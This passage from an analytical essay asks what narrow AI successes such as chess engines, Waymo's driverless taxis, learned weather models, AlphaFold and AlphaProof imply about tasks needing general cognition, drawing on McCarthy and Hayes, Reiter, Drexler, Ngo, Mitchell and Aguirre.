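Early AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to give programs everyday knowledge in the form of logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) worked through a plan to look up a person's number in a telephone book and call them. To prove that the plan works, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

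The **frame problem** is that a description of what an action does must also cover everything the action leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts that can change, this may take m × n statements, so 50 actions and 1,000 facts could need 50,000. A chess program avoids the problem because its code changes only the squares involved in a move, and the rules guarantee that the other squares stay the same.

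Logicians later found compact ways to state that an action leaves everything else the same, but these work only if someone has listed the action's effects correctly. McCarthy and Hayes had also noticed how hard that is. A phone call can fail because someone has torn the page out of the telephone book, the telephone system is out of order, or the other person has fallen ill. They could add a condition for each exception but could always think of more. They suggested a rule that a call *normally* succeeds unless the program has information to the contrary, and warned that the idea was very tentative.

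Databases usually avoid such gaps by assuming that there are none. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the **closed-world assumption**. Under it, a program treats anything it can't prove true as false. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, we can reasonably conclude that the airline has no such flight.

In another of his examples, a database covers four teachers, a, b, c and d, and records that a and b teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, the program can conclude that c and d don't teach B. Without it, the program can't conclude that about any teacher, because a missing entry might be a fact that nobody recorded. Reiter points out that the assumption presumes complete knowledge of the subject. In a later abstract, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981), he distinguishes a further assumption,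 that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist.

The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a parcel is in Leeds or York. A program using the assumption can't prove that the parcel is in Leeds, so it infers that the parcel isn't there. It infers the same about York, which contradicts the record. Poker programs avoid this by giving each possible hand a probability.

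The rules of chess make both of Reiter's assumptions true. A square with no piece recorded on it is empty, and there are no pieces besides those on the board. The same assumptions are risky when handling a customer's complaint, because a salesperson may have promised a delivery date over the telephone without recording it in the customer's file.

Dreyfus went further and doubted that the relevant facts could be listed at all. AI researchers assumed that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent. Dreyfus thought that facts mean little without an informal sense of context, which he traced to people's bodies, goals and culture. For example, a curt email might signal anger from one customer but be normal from another.

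Neural networks weaken part of Dreyfus's argument, because a network can learn to use a fact without anyone first writing down what it means. But a network can use only what is in its input, and it needs enough examples to learn what is relevant. His objection remains strong where people know the important facts but nobody has recorded them.

### When experience can teach a skill

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. Daniel Kahneman researched errors of judgement, and Gary Klein researched experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

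By this standard, people can develop real skill at chess, poker, nursing and fighting fires, but not at picking stocks or making long-term political forecasts. Poker qualifies despite the luck because good bets reliably improve a player's chances. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who would get typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. A program trained on his records would also have learned to predict typhoid from his hunches.

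The two conditions apply fairly directly to learned programs, but a program can beat people even on tasks where both perform rather poorly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 showed no clear difference. The formulas did well because they use weak cues more consistently than people do. A formula for predicting who will repay a loan is extremely narrow and often wrong, but lenders still prefer it to a loan officer's judgement.

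Kahneman and Klein also list what a formula needs before it can replace an expert: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change (and a benefit that justifies the cost). The list was about simple formulas, but it roughly matches four of the six features. It doesn't include a complete record of the state or isolation from the rest of the world.

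### Driving

Another old explanation for why some tasks are hard is that they involve perception. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find seeing easy and chess difficult, although seeing takes far more computation.

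Driving is an open-world task that depends on perception. A child may run into the road, or a police officer may wave cars through a red light. Yet Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts the reductions at 85% for suspected serious injuries, 96% for crashes at intersections and 92% for crashes with pedestrians.

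Waymo's *Safety Impact* applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, though these newer figures haven't been through peer review.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

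The first row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, the true reduction could still be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance.

Other studies found similar results, although the size of the effect varies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

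In Jang's analysis of fairly serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal.

There are several reasons not to call this superhuman driving.

- *The comparison group.* The human rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A system can be much safer than this average and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has good mileage data for such drivers.
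- *The conditions.* The figures cover surface streets in five areas, none with much snow, and exclude motorways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.
- *Empty cars.* A taxi with nobody in it has nobody to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes caused injuries. It can't explain the whole safety record, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

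Waymo's record also does not carry over to other driving systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

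Driving also has several features of a closed task. The car can take only a few actions, mainly steering, braking and accelerating. Developers can train the driving system in simulation, and a crash is usually easy to recognise. When a situation is unclear, the car can often stop, which a chess program can't do mid-game. Waymo closes the task further by choosing which cities its cars drive in and mapping the roads.

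Waymo relies partly on people to handle what remains open in driving. A car in a confusing or unusual situation can request information from a remote employee. In December 2025 the company also described a driving model with a component trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The component uses Gemini's broad knowledge to interpret rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The crash figures cover several generations of software, so they don't show how much this component contributes. Testing the same cars without the component, and without remote help, would show how much safe driving depends on each.

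Waymo's cars are therefore specialised, and their record suggests that routine driving on familiar streets needs very little general cognition. It doesn't establish that driving as a whole can be done without it, because the cars can get help from people and a general model in the rare situations where general cognition would be most useful.

### Weather

Weather forecasting has even richer input than driving, but the laws of physics don't change and nobody is trying to outwit the forecaster. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into a grid and use physical equations to compute how each part will change. The alternative is to train a neural network on past weather.

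GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It describes the atmosphere with about 235 million numbers, predicts their values six hours ahead, and repeats this to forecast ten days. It was more accurate than the best conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which predicts a range of possible outcomes, beat the Centre's equivalent forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures in 2024. The Centre began running a learned model alongside its conventional one in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

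These networks still depend on conventional physics for their starting point. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps in the data, which forecasters fill by combining the measurements with a physical model. The networks' training records were produced the same way.

Learned weather models are also weaker on weather unlike anything in their training records. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared several of them, including GraphCast, with the Centre's conventional forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The conventional forecast was consistently better, and the learned models tended to underestimate the extremes. Physical equations still apply to an unprecedented heatwave, while a network has to extrapolate from past weather. As the climate warms, such cases will become more common even though the laws of physics stay the same.

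### Which features narrow success needs

Three features appear necessary, at least in a weakened form.

- *A measure of success.* It needn't be cheap, since a protein experiment can take months, or quick, since it takes millions of miles to measure the rate of serious crashes. But without one, designers have nothing to train towards and no way to tell if the system works.
- *Many cases.* They can come from self-play, experiments, historical records or simulation.
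- *Stability.* The cases must remain a good guide to new ones. Fixed rules help, but they aren't enough when an opponent or a changing climate produces unfamiliar cases.

A fixed set of actions also seems necessary, but this is nearly part of the definition of "narrow". A program that can only output a list of coordinates can't take other actions, such as calling a laboratory.

A complete record of the state clearly helps but isn't necessary, given the results in poker. Exact checking that takes little effort helps because, like self-play, it gives the system far more practice. Isolation from the rest of the world is a matter of degree. AlphaFold can often predict a protein's structure without information about its binding partners, and Waymo's cars can get human help. Outside influences do the most damage when they are frequent, important and different each time, as they may be in complaint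 handling.

This conclusion rests on a handful of successes, and engineers chose the tasks partly for their convenient features. A feature the tasks share might therefore reflect what engineers like to work on rather than what narrow systems need. A narrow system that handled complaints well without records of how earlier complaints turned out would be strong evidence against the list.

A task can have a large input and still be closed. GraphCast takes in hundreds of millions of numbers, but they describe most of what determines the weather over the next few days, and the following week's measurements show whether the forecast was right. Handling a customer's complaint can be an open task even if the complaint is only fifty words long, because it may leave out the fact that matters most.

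## What narrow successes show about other tasks

The last step in the argument from narrow success is that other valuable tasks are similar enough to chess or protein structure prediction for narrow systems to do them too. Few whole jobs resemble chess. But people can split a job into parts, and some parts may have more of the six features of a closed task than the whole job does.

### Many services instead of one agent

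The engineer Eric Drexler gives the most developed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI could come to do everything a general agent could do without anyone building such an agent. Developers would instead build a growing collection of *services*, each of which carries out a bounded task such as translating a document. One of these services would develop new services.

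Drexler's model for this is a large organisation. A chemical-processing company needs expertise in organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and nobody would gain much by doing all four jobs. A manager has to coordinate the specialists but needs only a small part of what each knows.

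A collection of services also needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A neural network could represent the task as a list of numbers q and each service as a list k, then choose the service with the highest *cosine similarity*:

similarity(q, k) = q · k / (|q| |k|)

Suppose a request to translate a letter is represented as (3, 4), a translation service as (4, 3) and an image service as (4, −3). The request's similarity to the translation service is 24/25 = 0.96 and its similarity to the image service is 0/25 = 0, so it goes to the translation service. Real systems use lists of up to thousands of numbers, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba has used this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If no existing service covers a task, the request goes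 to a service that trains a new system, which makes the first use slow and expensive.

Drexler says that the complete collection of services would itself be a general artificial intelligence, though not a single agent with its own goals. Individual services may also contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. A translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, even though it only translates text. A system with that knowledge has a model of the world beyond its task, so it has part of what "general cognition" means here. Stockfish has no such model. Drexler's argument therefore supports the last step only for services that don't need such a model.

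In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, but language models showed that a single general technology can translate, summarise and write code. He concedes that this significantly, though not decisively, weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He adds that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks with extra training and instructions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* agrees with much of his earlier report but criticises it for neglecting general models and giving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task.

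### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) claim that specialist AI systems will outperform generalist ones. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it contained something like that specialist.

The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next one. If it predicts 0, it is right about the sequence 01010 and wrong about 01011. If both sequences count equally, it does no better than a program that predicts 1. To do better, a program has to treat some sequences as more likely than others, which may help with one kind of problem and hurt with another.

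The theorem is correct, but the tasks people care about are not a fair sample of all possible problems. Many involve the same language, arithmetic and physical world, so one set of assumptions can help with a lot of them. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that beats specialists at most useful tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues' other main reason for favouring specialisation is *negative transfer*, which happens when training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. This depends on the tasks, and they accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. Their leading example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold. In 2026, specialised models still predicted protein structures far better than general language models did, which supports their view.

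These narrow successes show that specialisation is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. As computing gets cheaper, designers may need to know less about proteins to build a good predictor, but the predictor may still do better if it is trained only on protein data.

However, Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't, rather than a fixed set of narrow systems. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would have much of what Chollet calls intelligence. Their paper therefore supports specialised *performance* but leaves open how general a system must be to acquire it.

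### Were the examples just the easy ones?

A common objection to generalizing from chess, Go and protein structure is that researchers chose these tasks because they suited computers. One reader of *The Problem*, an essay about AI risk, suggested wording the optimistic inference roughly as follows: AI routinely outperforms people in narrow domains, and it would be unexpected if this suddenly stopped for all remaining tasks. But a pattern among chosen examples may not hold for the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 valuable tasks are closed, and researchers attempt ten of those and succeed at nine. Their 90% success rate is good evidence about the other ten closed tasks but almost none about the 80 open ones.

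Defenders of the argument can reply that the tasks in the examples have become less closed over time, from chess to driving on public roads, and that engineers can change a task to suit a program, as Waymo did by mapping its streets. This is a good reply for partly open tasks, but it offers little evidence about tasks with neither a clear measure of success nor many similar cases to learn from.

Success at another game or scientific benchmark would do little to answer the objection. A better test would be to pick tasks at random from job descriptions, before anyone knows which ones suit a computer, and count how many a narrow system can take over.

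### Who turns the problem into a task?

Before AlphaFold could predict anything, people had to decide that a list of atomic coordinates was a useful answer, devise a score for it and collect structures to train on. On this view, people supplied the general cognition by turning an open scientific problem into a well-defined task. Drexler accepts part of this, writing that automated search still requires people to define what to search through, and that defining tasks will depend on human insight "for some time to come".

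People can hand over a task to a machine without being able to specify it, provided they have left enough examples of doing it. Nobody has written a formal definition of good translation, for example, but developers trained translation systems on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the task was implicit in the pairs. People still had to produce those examples, and a new kind of task doesn't come with any.

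A different reply is that people only have to set up a task once. If a team spends 1,000 hours setting up a task that then comes up a million times, each case takes 3.6 seconds of human thought. Building the system required general cognition, but general cognition is a tiny part of the work after that. This seems right for protein structures, since every protein poses the same kind of question. It fails where each case is a new kind of problem. In a difficult customer complaint, working out what the customer wants and what would count as a good result may be most of the job.

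General models may eventually set up tasks themselves. People would then have less to do, but the setup would still require general cognition, which another machine would provide.

### Running a company

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a more specific objection in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He distinguishes two ways of building AI that can do many tasks. Developers can train a system on each task separately, or they can train one system on something broad, such as predicting text, so that it can take on new tasks with little or no further training. He expects the first approach to work for tasks with plenty of data. His main example of a task that lacks enough data is being the chief executive of a large company.

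A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and gives speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, the government and how they will all change over decades. Nobody can simulate all of this accurately enough to produce millions of practice runs, as AlphaZero's designers did for chess, and there have been too few real chief executives to train on instead. Ngo doesn't rule out training directly on such tasks, but he expects developers to succeed sooner with systems that generalise from other tasks.

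Drexler would divide the chief executive's job between people and AI systems. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out the parts within fixed budgets. Institutions already work this way, and he points out that they have sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding the whole project.

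Dividing up the job reduces how much any one system has to know. A system that forecasts sales or checks contracts has thousands of past cases to learn from. But someone still has to judge whether the company should be in this business at all, and that decision depends on the wide context that Ngo describes. In Drexler's scheme, people make such decisions, so no narrow system has to be trained for them, but this also means that the scheme isn't an example of narrow systems running a company. He has also written, in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role among AI systems, which would make at least one part of the collection a generalist.

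### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus, the early critic of computer chess, objected to treating each success in AI as a step towards general intelligence. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon, when climbing taller trees would never get it there.

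The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that four fallacies make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. For example, people hailed Deep Blue, and later the language model GPT-3, as steps towards general AI. In her view, such forecasts keep failing because machines lack common sense.

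This objection counts against people who expect narrow systems to improve, one benchmark at a time, until they can handle everything. It matters less for Drexler, who needs only enough separate services to cover the useful tasks, even if none of them becomes more general. But it also counts against optimists about general AI. Someone who dismisses AlphaFold as irrelevant to open-world tasks can't consistently cite a language model's exam results as proof that it will soon run a company, because passing exams may not be progress toward that either.

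It is a fallacy to assume that progress on narrow tasks will continue toward general cognition, but assuming that it will stop is also a guess. AlphaGo never became a general system, but its methods were useful for building more general ones. It combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train language models to reason.

### Why mathematics went differently from chess

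Mathematics is a good test of the argument because it is formal, like chess. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in its language. Drexler compares generating code together with such proofs to playing Go, because a proof either passes or fails. One might therefore expect narrow systems to dominate mathematics too.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two specialised systems had solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and a proof checker. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

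A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points at the same competition, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. By September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* FrontierMath requires answers rather than formal proofs, so this score isn't directly comparable with AlphaProof's. Still, general models now lead at solving problems as people usually state them, while at chess they remain about as strong as good club players.

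| | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Possible next steps | about 35 legal moves | no fixed list, since a proof may introduce any new idea |
| Source of practice | the program's own games | problems that someone has to supply |
| Useful outside knowledge | almost none | ideas from other branches of mathematics |
| Best narrow system that general models had to beat | far stronger than any human | about as good as a silver medallist in 2024 |

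The last row explains part of the contrast. General models overtook specialised provers that performed at the level of very talented students. If the best chess engine had only been as good as a strong club player, general models would have caught up with it by now too.

No theorem prover pulled as far ahead of people as Stockfish did, partly because the possible steps in a proof can't all be listed. A chess program can list every legal move and search through the results. A mathematician can introduce a new definition or prove a preliminary result that nobody asked for, so a program needs a way to judge which of the endless possible steps are worth trying. Even AlphaProof relied on a language model for this. Practice material is also harder to produce. A chess program can create new positions by playing itself, but most mathematical statements that a program could generate at random are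 trivial or pointless. To train AlphaProof, the leading narrow system of 2024, its designers relied on a general model, a version of Gemini, to translate about a million existing problems into formal language.

Broad knowledge is also more useful in mathematics than in chess, where knowing about other subjects doesn't help in finding a better move. A problem about whole numbers may have a solution that uses geometry, and books and papers explain in words how people found such connections.

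Differences in training effort may also explain the contrast. DeepMind gave its 2025 Olympiad model extra training on theorem proving, as well as a collection of good solutions and general hints for this kind of problem, so the model's skill did not come only from general training. Training a general model on chess with the same effort would help to show how much of the contrast comes from the tasks themselves. Unequal effort also makes mathematics an imperfect test of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialists win when resources are limited, because a prover with the budget of a leading general model might have stayed ahead.

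### Required, helpful or used

People who draw lessons from narrow successes often conflate three claims: that a task does not *require* general cognition, that general cognition does not *help* with the task, and that developers will not *use* general cognition for it. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

A single narrow system that succeeds at a task shows that the task doesn't require general cognition. Chess programs refuted Douglas Hofstadter's prediction that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. General models lead in mathematics, but this doesn't prove that research mathematics requires general cognition, because someone may yet build a narrow prover that catches up. Nobody has a narrow system that succeeds at tasks like running a company, and successes at other tasks don't show that one is possible.

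A narrow system can succeed at a task without general cognition, but it doesn't follow that general cognition is useless for that task. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare systems with and without it. General cognition appears to add nothing to a modern chess engine, but in mathematics, AlphaProof needed a general model to prepare its practice problems. The claim that general cognition doesn't help is therefore false as a general rule, although it may be true of many closed tasks.

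The third claim is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and cost matters as much as possibility. Suppose a general model costs G to train and a to adapt to each task, while a narrow system costs F per task. The general model is cheaper for n tasks when

n > G / (F − a)

If a general model costs $1 billion to build and $100,000 to adapt to each task, and a narrow system costs $5 million per task, the general model is cheaper for 205 or more tasks, even if a narrow system could be built for every one of them. These figures are invented, and a narrow system may be worth the extra money where it performs much better. But a company that wants to serve thousands of kinds of customer has a reason to prefer one adaptable model.

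Events since 2019 mostly count against the third claim. One reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* commented that the trend was towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, rather than Drexler's millions of separate ones. Drexler wrote in 2019 that general agents would probably be built unless someone prevented it, because so many people want to build them. DeepMind reportedly decided to disband the original AlphaFold team and move resources to Gemini, which fits this pattern.

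In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger from AI comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. He recommends that developers build "Tool AI", which avoids that combination, and gives AlphaFold as one example of AI worth building. A general system could also qualify as Tool AI if it acted only under close human control. His argument is based on safety, and AlphaFold's success supports it by showing that at least some of the scientific benefits people hope for from general AI are available without building it.

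But Aguirre doesn't expect companies to settle for narrow tools voluntarily, even if those tools work well. He thinks they are pursuing general AI because it could replace human workers across much of an economy that produces about $100 trillion a year. He therefore proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers may use.
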